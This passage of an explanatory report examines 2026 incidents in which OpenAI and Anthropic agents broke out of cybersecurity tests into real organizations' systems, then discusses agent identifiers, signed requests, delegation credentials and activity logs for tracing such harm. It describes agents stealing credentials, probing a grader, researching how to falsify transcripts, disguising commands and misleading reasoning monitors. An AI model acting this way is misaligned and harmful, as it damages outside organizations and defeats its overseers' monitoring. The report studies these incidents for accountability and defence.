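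The accounts roughly agree on when OpenAI realized its agent was responsible. Reuters's sources said this happened only after Hugging Face's post of July 16, at least a week after the agent first tried to break out. Forlini, also citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI employees began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of July 18 and 19. This fits OpenAI's own dates for the alert and the match.

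The two companies' technical records also differ on timing. According to noze's account of Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agent was running commands with full privileges on the machine hosted at Modal from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's list of events has the first code running there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. OpenAI may have listed the earliest events it could confirm. The gap of several hours doesn't cast doubt on who was responsible, but it could matter in a dispute over when the operator should have noticed.

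The count of affected organizations also changed. On July 28, Modal's technology chief confirmed to Axios that the agent had hacked a customer's assets (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). The next day, Hugging Face amended its timeline to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. OpenAI meanwhile said that its models had entered four accounts on four public services. Reconstructing the full incident therefore requires records from at least OpenAI, Hugging Face, Modal and its customer, and Organization 1 and its user.

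### Which model did what

The intrusion looked to Hugging Face like the work of one persistent attacker, and the company wrote of "the agent" throughout its timeline. OpenAI could see many agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had also released to the public, and an internal-only research model, which it had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to the research model. Agents running on it found most of the ways in, took control of a production machine, and reached private code, cloud systems and Hugging Face's internal messaging service. They also took over the machine at Modal.

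OpenAI attributes fewer acts to GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of them built on what other agents had found. One agent checked that some exposed Hugging Face logins worked and created a repository. Another repeated an existing attack on a different production machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to go further. A third copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. A fourth used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of another dataset.

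Hugging Face could not have made this division from its own traces. When one agent posts a stolen credential and an agent on a different model uses it, the victim sees the same credential twice. OpenAI could separate the two because it had each agent's transcript and knew which model had produced it. No outsider has checked the division act by act, and it is convenient for OpenAI because the model with the larger role was never meant for customers. However, OpenAI did disclose its commercial model's involvement, which it could have left out of its account.

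The number of models involved was uncertain at first. OpenAI's July statement named two but described them as part of "a combination", and its president, Greg Brockman, pointed out in an interview that this wording did not limit the number to two. According to the August report, two models were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. A third was involved only in the July 19 attacks on OpenAI's own systems, where it obtained signing keys that earlier agents had left behind.

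### The independent review

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at the company examining the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

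They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which then delegated parts of the work. The attack therefore traces back to about 700 sessions, most of them connected only through notes that OpenAI had never intended them to exchange.

The review also gives a different motive from the companies' accounts. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI writes that its agents were looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not submit it because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had not earned. In this account, they attacked Hugging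 Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The reviewers could judge the agents' motives better than Hugging Face could, because they could read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face could see only the commands. It is harder to weigh the reviewers' interpretation against OpenAI's, since OpenAI had the same transcripts and more. With 700 agents, both motives were probably present. The disagreement makes little difference to who was responsible, but it affects the remedy, because hiding a test's solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had the answers.

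OpenAI's explanation cites faults in both the test and the models. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 are thought to be impossible, and together they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The models had also learned to exploit their environment, because training had sometimes rewarded this when the proper tools did not work, according to the summary of the report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

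The agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, hoping to fool the scoring program. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found places where an agent appeared to run one command while running another, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if the log accurately recorded the command the agent wrote, but the command did something other than what it appeared to do. Either way, a transcript is safer evidence when an investigator can compare it with a record the agent could not influence, such as the victim's.

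The reviewers describe several limits on their work. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on July 13, and excluded its own investigation and the later attacks on its systems. The reviewers therefore could not check how OpenAI had missed the earlier signals or how it had made the match. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and say those agents were often unreliable. They also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers, and say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their conclusions.

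### Anthropic's search for its own victims

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three incidents by July 24. On July 27, it notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the three affected organizations. It published its findings on July 30, while still trying to reach one of the organizations.

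As soon as Anthropic found each transcript, it knew which model and run had produced it, and that the operator was Anthropic together with Irregular. It still had to discover that the target was real. In each test, Claude was told to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text, and was wrongly told that it had no internet access. A transcript of an attack on a real company therefore looked much like a transcript of a successful test.

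In one incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one that belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

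The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything. The methods were basic, such as guessing weak passwords, and the earliest of these incidents dated from April, so for about three months nobody was looking for a culprit. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the malicious package, which protected later users but did not lead anyone to Anthropic. Claude's code ran even on the security company's scanner, which existed to examine suspicious packages.

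### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a group of them. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The missed group contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

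Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those. According to Anthropic's assessment of September 9, the scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. By Anthropic's account, all four were known before this scan began, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as necessary to find them.

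Finding all four cases again is reassuring, but it is a modest test of the method because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because Claude's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated misled them. An investigator who uses one model to search another's transcripts therefore needs evidence besides the second model's own explanation, such as the network addresses in the first stage of the scan.

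By September Anthropic had notified all the affected parties. It had also signed an agreement for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These terms were broader than those given to the reviewers at OpenAI. The four incidents do not include one that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it then took unauthorized actions.

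### How Anthropic changed its account of the cause

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Someone had left the internet connected but told Claude it wasn't, so Claude mistook real companies for parts of the exercise. The main evidence was Claude's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

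By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its investigators had resumed the transcripts from particular points after changing the evidence shown to the model. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding history, and those copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

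The other two models studied in depth had different faults. Opus 4.7 realized its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When the investigators added hints that it lacked permission, it attacked much less often. The internal research model had stopped on its own once it realized its target was real, and in July Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. But when the investigators reran the transcript from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

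The change added the model's own conduct as a cause but did not affect who was responsible for the runs. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated, so the misconfiguration remains a cause. The model's conduct is the hardest cause to establish. Doing so took six weeks, the full transcripts and the ability to rerun the models, none of which the affected companies had. An outside court or regulator relying on the July report would have had an incomplete explanation, even though the developer was trying to be open.

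### The two cases compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | Hugging Face, by July 13, from its own security alerts | Anthropic, on July 24 for three incidents and in August for the fourth |
| Time to attribution | 9 days after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems; 4 days after its public disclosure | Almost none once Anthropic found the transcripts, but about 3 months after the earliest of the first three incidents and 7 months after the fourth |
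| Linking evidence | Credentials that Hugging Face had already rotated, the name of OpenAI's server, a shared staging account | Transcripts that recorded the model, the run and the real target |
| Who told whom | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public (July 16); OpenAI told Hugging Face (July 20) and the public (July 21) | Anthropic notified Irregular and three organizations (July 27), then told the public (July 30); it disclosed the fourth incident on September 9 |

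Both cases are public because a developer searched its own records and published what it found, so they don't show how often agents harm outsiders without anyone noticing. Anthropic found four cases only after another company's scandal gave it a reason to search, which suggests that other companies have undiscovered cases too, but not how many.

OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models, so they could read every transcript without asking a customer and did not have to trace an outside account to a real name, as most investigators would have to. If a paying customer's agent had broken into Hugging Face, the provider would have had to find the session among those of all its other customers, decide how much it could reveal, and find out whether the account's owner was the one using it.

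A hostile operator would make almost every part of the tracing harder. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, and Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions. OpenAI's agents hid some of their traffic from Hugging Face, but they had no reason to hide who ran them, and they left the name of OpenAI's server where Hugging Face could find it. A criminal could use an open-weight model and keep no transcripts. Most importantly, a criminal would not call the victim to ask for the stolen passwords to be changed. OpenAI made such a call to Hugging Face, and that is how the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same attack.

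## Identifiers that agents present to other organizations

An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents to an outside organization to show what it is and who is responsible for it. Many agents present no identifier. Hugging Face went a week without knowing whose agent had broken in, partly because the agent's requests did not identify its operator. Researchers have proposed several designs for identifiers, and engineers at Cloudflare, Google and Amazon are drafting technical standards.

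### What an identifier should name

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for AI that work like an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance and incident records of that particular aircraft as well as those of its type. Each identifier would attach to an instance, which is one user's continuous interaction with a system, or roughly a session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or if an attacker hijacked one of them.

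The ID that Chan and colleagues propose consists of a unique string for the instance and attributes that might include the model's documentation, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that it created or that created it. In one example, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent creates subagents on several companies' models. Each subagent gives its ID to the phone company. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and ask its provider to identify the user, with a warrant if necessary. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably have used IP addresses instead, and that the ID would mainly save time. A user could also break the links by copying text by hand from one session into another.

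To help a victim trace a harm, an identifier would ideally name five things:

- the instance, so that the model provider can find the right session
- the model and its version
- the operator
- a contact who reads complaints and can stop the agent
- the limits of the agent's authority, meaning what the operator has allowed it to do

The victim does not need to see all of this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent. The paper compares it to a license plate, which anyone can write down but only a registry can link to a driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it when a victim has a good reason to ask.

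An ordinary login token identifies an agent only to the website that issued it. Two victims of the same agent would hold unrelated tokens, and neither token would connect a subagent to the agent that created it.

### Labels and credentials

Because anyone can write a label, a verifiable credential adds a digital signature that the recipient can check. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, describes three attacks that a credential has to withstand: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging an ID in another organization's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and signatures prevent forgery. To stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the issuer has to tie the ID to the particular outputs of the agent it describes.

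A credential can pass all these checks and still be wrong. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's documentation, so a secure link to that documentation would have led to an outdated description. Issuers can also be careless or dishonest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes how TrustARC certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites TrustARC certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it had not certified.

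### How a website checks a signed request

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for signing the web requests that bots and agents send. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, an existing method for signing chosen parts of a web request. If firm A used it for the agent that checks prices in firm B's shop, the process would go like this:

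1. A generates a pair of linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and A keeps it secret. The public key can check those signatures but cannot make new ones.
2. A publishes the public key in a small file at a standard address on its own website. The file can include the dates on which the key becomes valid and expires.
3. When the agent sends a request, A's software chooses the fields to sign. These must include the site it is contacting and the web address where A publishes its key. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a short code that identifies the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
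4. The software signs these fields with the private key and attaches the result to the request in three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a request but don't appear on the page.
5. B's server reads the address in the headers, downloads A's file and finds the matching key. It can store the key so that it doesn't have to download the file every time.
6. B's server uses the key to check the signature and confirms that it has not expired. If anyone has changed a signed field, the check fails.

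B can then record A's address in its logs and set rules for it, such as a maximum number of requests per minute. A company that handles B's traffic can do the checking instead. The harness sends the requests and can also sign them, so the model isn't involved.

A valid signature proves that someone with A's private key signed those fields. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. B recognizes A by the address where A publishes its keys, so A can replace a key and B will still recognize it.

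If A signs only the required fields, the signature works for any page on B's site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Anyone who captured one of A's requests could reuse its signature during that time, so ten thousand requests with the same signature don't prove that A sent them all. A can prevent most such reuse by also signing the page address and the type of request, but the draft leaves that optional. To use the signatures as evidence later, B would need to have saved them along with A's public key, because A may have since removed the key from its website.

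### Comparison with older methods

Most bots that identify themselves do so with a user-agent string, a short piece of text that names the browser or bot. Anyone can copy another bot's string. Honest operators also have a reason to use a browser's name, because some pages don't display properly otherwise. In Staufer and colleagues' survey, six products presented themselves as Chrome, some perhaps for this reason.

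Some operators publish a list of the IP addresses their agents use. An address is harder to fake than text, but if an operator rents its machines from a cloud company, little connects a listed address to that operator rather than to the company's other customers. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. A cryptographic signature stays valid whichever machine sends the request, and a small firm can afford to use one because the firm needs only a website.

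An operator could instead agree on a password with each website, but this is impractical for an agent that visits thousands of sites. A password also makes poor evidence. Because the website knows it too, the operator can argue that the website made up the incriminating request. A key pair avoids this problem because only the operator has the private key needed to sign requests.

None of these methods tells a victim whom to contact. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators publish a "card" for each agent. The card can include the agent's name, a contact for complaints, its purpose, how many requests to expect from it, and whether it acts on a user's request or browses on its own. Anyone can publish a registry, which is a list of links to these cards. Operators write their own cards and can leave out nearly everything,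 including the contact.

### Showing that someone authorized the agent

A delegation credential is meant to show that someone at A allowed the agent to do what it is doing, which a signature from A's website doesn't show. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a credential built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These standards already let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings without learning their airline password.

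In this design, A's pricing manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are. The manager registers the agent there and signs a statement authorizing it to act. The agent can then present three tokens. The first identifies the manager, the second describes the agent, and the third, the delegation token, links the two. The delegation token can also list what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where to check whether the manager has withdrawn it. B verifies all three tokens before letting the agent in.

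In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's own password. The portal gives it every record, including a video with a specialist's spoken assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and nobody notices its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent had presented a credential that listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

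People find it easiest to give an agent permissions in ordinary language, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" is ambiguous, and a model may misread it or follow an attacker's instructions. Formal rules are reliable but tedious to write. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules about which files and services the agent may use, and that the user approve the result. Ordinary software then enforces the rules even if the agent misbehaves. But users who have to approve too many requests tend to stop reading them, so the design works best when approvals are rare.

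These limits would not have protected B's shop, because A's manager would have authorized the agent to read B's product pages, and every request in the flood was for one of those pages. Preventing the flood would have required a limit in the credential on the number of requests, and someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

Payment companies have gone further because a purchase has an obvious limit, the price. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the purchase and returns a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check an agent's identity, and OpenAI and Stripe share a procedure for agents at checkout. *Provable Authority* proposes adding a check on running totals. Without one, an agent with a $100 budget could send two $80 orders at the same moment, and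 each would appear to be within budget. The proposed system sets aside the money for one order before it checks the next, then issues a credential that works only once. It also looks up the agent's authority in the same company records that cover human employees.

A credential tied to a named person doesn't show which software is using it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), which has a working prototype, addresses this by checking the operator's biometrics and having the agent produce a mathematical proof of the program it is running. Such a proof would show that someone had replaced the agent's code, but probably not that a malicious web page had misled the agent, because the code would be unchanged.

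### Standards and adoption

NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, the initiative names agent identity, authorization and security as priorities, but these priorities don't give operators anything to implement. In April, *AI Identity* (2026) reported that no technical standard covered a delegation from beginning to end and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. It also found that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. A victim might therefore not know whom to hold liable, even with a credential proving that the agent had exceeded its authority.

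The IETF's work is more concrete. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) presented Web Bot Auth as an informational document. Its only author was from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and manages their traffic. By September 2026 it had a second author, from Google, and the version history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that a working group adopted it on September 1. It is now a candidate for a formal standard, but it is still a draft that the group can change or abandon, and the current version expires in March 2027. The agent card proposal is at an earlier stage. It was still an individual draft when Guerreiro and co-authors revised it in October 2026.

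Other researchers want identifiers to include more information. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes headers that identify the agent and the user it represents, and state what the agent intends to do. Websites would check a signature in the headers against a registry of approved operators' keys. The headers would be part of ordinary web requests, so websites would not need a new kind of connection to read them.

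The IETF draft makes allowances for operators that sign their requests in an older format, so some operators already sign. Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature, but it is unclear how many agents sign theirs. The closest thing to an adoption figure comes from Staufer and colleagues' survey, in which most products had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI, a much easier standard to meet than signing requests.

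### What firm B would learn

The table shows what B would learn about the weekend flood if A's agent had presented each kind of identifier.

| Finding | Signed request | Delegation tokens | Instance ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent did it | The sender declares itself automated, but may be a plain script | The sender declares itself an AI agent | The sender declares itself an AI agent |
| The model | No | Only if the agent's token names it | Yes |
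| The session | No | Only if the agent's token identifies the instance | Yes |
| The account | No | The manager's login with the identity provider, not A's account with provider P | P can look it up |
| The operator | The website that publishes the key | The person or firm that authorized the agent | Only if someone has linked A's identity to the ID |
| The developer | No | Only if the agent's token names it | Yes, from the model's documentation |

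A signed request identifies little more than the operator, but that is the most useful information in this case because it lets B contact A without involving P. If A had rented a ready-made agent from a software company, the signature might name that company instead, and B would have to ask it which customer was responsible.

B could also have used the signature to limit the damage before anyone was awake. If A's card listed a rate of about one request per second and B's server received forty, the server could have slowed everything signed by A and kept the shop open for other customers. B can already limit requests by IP address, but that fails if A's agent runs on many machines. Reaching a person at A would have been harder, because an email sent to A's contact address on Sunday morning would have waited until Monday unless A had someone on call.

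None of the identifiers would tell B why the flood happened.

### Hostile agents and stolen keys

Criminals will not sign requests with their real names. They also don't need a hosted model, whose provider might require identifiers, because they can run an open-weight model themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Meunier and Major accept this limit. Their protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognize them, and it does not stop an operator from abandoning one web address and starting again under another.

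Escaped agents are a harder case because their operators are not trying to hide. An operator could sign all traffic leaving its network, whatever the agent was doing. But OpenAI's agents got out by an unintended route and attacked Hugging Face partly from another company's machine, which OpenAI's signing system would not have covered. Anthropic and Irregular believed their test agents had no internet access, so they would have had no reason to sign the agents' traffic.

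Identifiers would therefore have helped little in the main intrusions of 2026. They are better suited to careless operators like A, and to milder cases, such as when Claude submitted real web forms during Anthropic's tests and internal use. Identifiers are more useful if many agent harms are accidents, but nobody has measured well how many are. Websites can also make a criminal's work harder by requiring an identifier before risky actions, because the criminal must then steal one.

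Criminals steal credentials, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did with keys to AI services. If a thief used A's signing key to attack B, B's evidence would strongly but wrongly implicate A. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a key immediately. A can delete the key from the file on its website, but other sites may keep accepting it until they next download that file, and the draft's example file allows them to wait a day.

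Operators can reduce the danger by using a separate key for each agent and short expiry times. A delegation token can also include an address where a website can check whether the token is still valid, but this only helps if the website checks. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive, because an innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. A signature alone may be enough evidence for B to block a key, but not to win a lawsuit.

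### Privacy

An agent that identifies itself everywhere creates a record of what its user reads and buys. Websites could combine their records to build a profile of that user, much as advertisers do with cookies. They could also try to influence the agent, for example by persuading it to recommend their products. A government could force a provider to reveal which user an ID belongs to, and a thief who obtained the same records could pick out wealthy targets. People who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers, would lose some of it.

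Some of these risks are avoidable. Meunier and Major advise operators to create keys for companies or roles, such as a news-gathering bot, rather than individual people. South and colleagues propose tokens that identify a person, but they also suggest a type of credential that lets the user disclose only the facts a website needs. The website might then learn that a real person is responsible for an agent without learning who.

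That would be enough for many visits, but not for a victim who wants compensation. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point to internet service providers, which know their customers' names and can share them in a criminal investigation. An intermediary could do the same for agents, although they leave open who should be able to demand a name and on what grounds. The intermediary would also have to protect a valuable collection of identities. This still seems better than giving every user's name to every website, because most agents will never harm anyone, so most names would never need to be disclosed.

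### Who controls access to the web

If websites admit only agents that they recognize, whoever decides which agents qualify gains power over the web. Large companies could easily qualify, but a hobbyist who runs an agent at home might have to rent one from a large company instead. Chan and colleagues (2024) raise this danger and point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the certificates that websites need for secure connections. A similar service could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents.

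Web Bot Auth is fairly open because anyone with a website can publish a key without permission, and websites can choose whose registry to use or use none. *Towards an Agent-First Web* relies on a registry of approved operators, which gives more power to whoever approves the operators.

An open protocol can still lead to concentrated control. Both IETF drafts leave it to websites to decide which agents to trust. A small shop is unlikely to judge thousands of unfamiliar agents, so it will probably adopt the defaults of the company that manages its traffic, and a few such companies could end up deciding for most websites. Cloudflare manages traffic in this way, and its engineers helped write both drafts. Companies that deal with unwanted bots all day have the most reason to work on the problem, so this isn't evidence of bad intent. Requiring these companies to explain why they blocked an agent,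 and to hear appeals, would address the danger more directly than any change to the signatures.

### When unsigned traffic is suspect

Meunier and Major argue that a website's operator learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. This is nearly right today but may not stay so. Suppose B's shop has 10,000 visitors, of whom 9,000 are people, 900 are honest agents and 100 are hostile agents. If nobody signs, 1% of unsigned visitors are hostile. If 90% of the honest agents start to sign, the figure rises only to 1.1%, because people don't sign and make up almost all unsigned traffic.

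The result changes if B can tell people from machines. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are hostile. If no agents sign, 10% of the unsigned agents are hostile. If 90% of the honest agents sign, 90 honest and 100 hostile agents remain unsigned, so 53% of the unsigned agents are hostile. A missing signature is therefore strong evidence of hostility only when most honest agents sign and the website can recognize unsigned agents as agents.

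*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) suggests that websites can often recognize web agents. It compared the requests of six agents and found technical inconsistencies that human browsing does not produce. Browser Use broke a rule that browsers normally follow, and did so in 89% of its requests. Skyvern looked almost like a person with a real browser. Such traits can help to identify the product but not the operator, and the agents that best imitate people will escape detection. Detectors also mistake people for agents. If B's detector caught every agent but also flagged 2% of the people, it would flag 370 visitors, of whom 180 were people and only 100 were hostile.

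Whether B should refuse such visitors depends on what it would lose. Refusal is worthwhile if

hostile visitors refused × harm each would do > honest visitors refused × value of each

If B refused everyone without a signature, it would turn away 9,090 honest visitors to stop 100 hostile ones. That would be worthwhile only if each hostile visit did more than 91 times as much harm as an honest visit is worth. If B refused only the 370 visitors its detector flagged, the ratio would fall to 2.7. Both figures assume that refusal keeps hostile visitors out, but a hostile operator can buy a new web address and sign from there. B would also have to be wary of unfamiliar signatures, which would put honest new operators at a disadvantage.

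An online shop would lose customers if it refused all unsigned requests for its product pages, though it can slow down visitors that make too many. It can be stricter where people rarely go, such as in the separate channels for agents that Chan and colleagues propose in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Websites could attract agents to these channels with faster service and higher request limits. A shop could require an identifier there without inconveniencing human customers, and in an emergency it could close the channel while people continued to shop.

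Requiring identifiers also makes sense where one action can do great harm. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests requiring them for large financial transactions and for services that let an agent contact people, such as telephone networks. A bank that refuses an anonymous agent's $50,000 transfer loses one customer's business for a day, while a fraudulent transfer could cost it the whole sum. For most other services, Chan and colleagues recommend letting agents without identifiers keep their access, perhaps with tighter limits.

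## Activity logs and who holds them

Firm B could use an identifier to find out whom to contact about the flood of requests, but somebody has to read the activity logs to learn why the requests came. An activity log is a time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and, if kept, its written reasoning. Provider P, firm A, the network companies between A and B, and B each record part of the incident.

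### What each party records

Provider P's log has an entry for every call to the model. A full entry contains the time, account, key, session, model version, and input and output text. Such an entry is the best evidence of which model selected an action and in which session, but it doesn't show whether A's software carried out the action, or how many times.

P's log also ties the session to an account, but this link is only as reliable as the customer's security. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been harvesting AI access tokens, which let them run models on other people's accounts. One theft can affect several providers. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed users' keys for all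 three companies' models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen keys in a campaign against multiple victims. P might notice a theft if a key is suddenly used at odd hours or from a new network.

Firm A's log can be the most complete, because A's software handles everything that passes between the model and the outside world. It can include A's instructions, every tool call and reply, the retries the software made on its own, and the person or schedule that started the task. Without it, an investigator can hardly tell a bad instruction from a bad setting. But A controls the log and may have the most to lose from its contents.

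Some operators have activity logs they never planned to keep. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from the threat research group Cisco Talos, explains that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave prompt logs on the machines that run them. Talos studied logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had every level of skill and used mostly closed models, so a provider may have held matching records. But hackers who expose their logs are careless, so the collection is weak evidence about those who delete theirs.

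Network companies may record the time of each connection, the addresses at both ends and the amount of data. Encryption usually hides the content. The addresses can lead to a hosting company and its customer, who may be the operator or another victim. Connection records may also indicate the model's provider. An agent on a hosted model must contact the provider before each new decision, so the records would show connections from A's machine to P between its requests to B. There would be no such connections if the model ran on A's machine.

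B's logs prove the damage and when it happened, but only from the moment B started recording. Securitricks' *Untangling a Linux Incident With an OpenAI Twist* (2026) summarizes a break-in at a technology organization that installed monitoring software after the attackers were already inside, so investigators could see little of what had happened before. A legitimate user had also asked OpenAI's Codex agent to help find the problem, and Codex's commands resembled the attackers' techniques and set off security alerts. An investigator with only the system log could have mistaken Codex for an intruder. The user's prompts to Codex would help distinguish its commands from the attackers', so victims have reason to keep their own agents' logs too.

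### Joining the records

Suppose that at 2:14 on Sunday morning A's agent asks for the price of a kettle, and B's struggling server sends only part of the page. The three parties' logs contain these four lines:

| Line | Kept by | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 02:14:07.2 | A's account, session 481, call 93. Output: fetch the page for kettle 12 |
| 2 | A | 02:14:07.5 | Session 481, call 93. Requested kettle 12 from B's shop, from address 203.0.113.7 |
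| 3 | B | 02:14:04.6 | Request for kettle 12 from 203.0.113.7. Sent 2,114 bytes before the connection failed |
| 4 | P | 02:14:08.1 | A's account, session 481, call 94. Input: a page of 2,114 bytes with no price |

Lines 1 and 2 share a session and call number, and lines 2 and 3 share a network address and a page. Lines 3 and 4 share the length of the broken page, if A's software passed the page to the model unchanged. Together, these matches connect the request on B's server to a session and an account at P.

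However, B's server appears to have answered the request about three seconds before A sent it, so B's clock is probably slow. If A's and P's clocks agree, B handled the request between 02:14:07.5 and 02:14:08.1, so its clock is 2.9 to 3.5 seconds slow. An investigator would look for the same gap in many other requests before correcting B's times. Companies can avoid most of this work by synchronizing their clocks with a common time service and recording the time zone.

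The session and call numbers in this example serve as a trace identifier, a string that software attaches to a task and passes to each service that works on it. If every service writes the string in its log, one search finds all the entries for the task. The search finds B's entries only if A's software sends the string with its requests and B records it. A hostile operator could omit the string or substitute somebody else's.

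If A kept no log, B and P would have to match line 3 with line 4 directly, by page, time and length. One match is weak evidence. Suppose 50 other sessions at P were reading B's shop that night, and each had a 10% chance of matching any given line in B's log by coincidence. A single line would match five unrelated sessions on average. Four lines together would match an average of 0.005 sessions (50 × 0.1⁴) if the coincidences were independent. They might not be, because two price-checking agents could go through the same catalogue in the same order. Unusual events, such as a page that broke off after 2,114 bytes, are therefore stronger evidence than ordinary requests.

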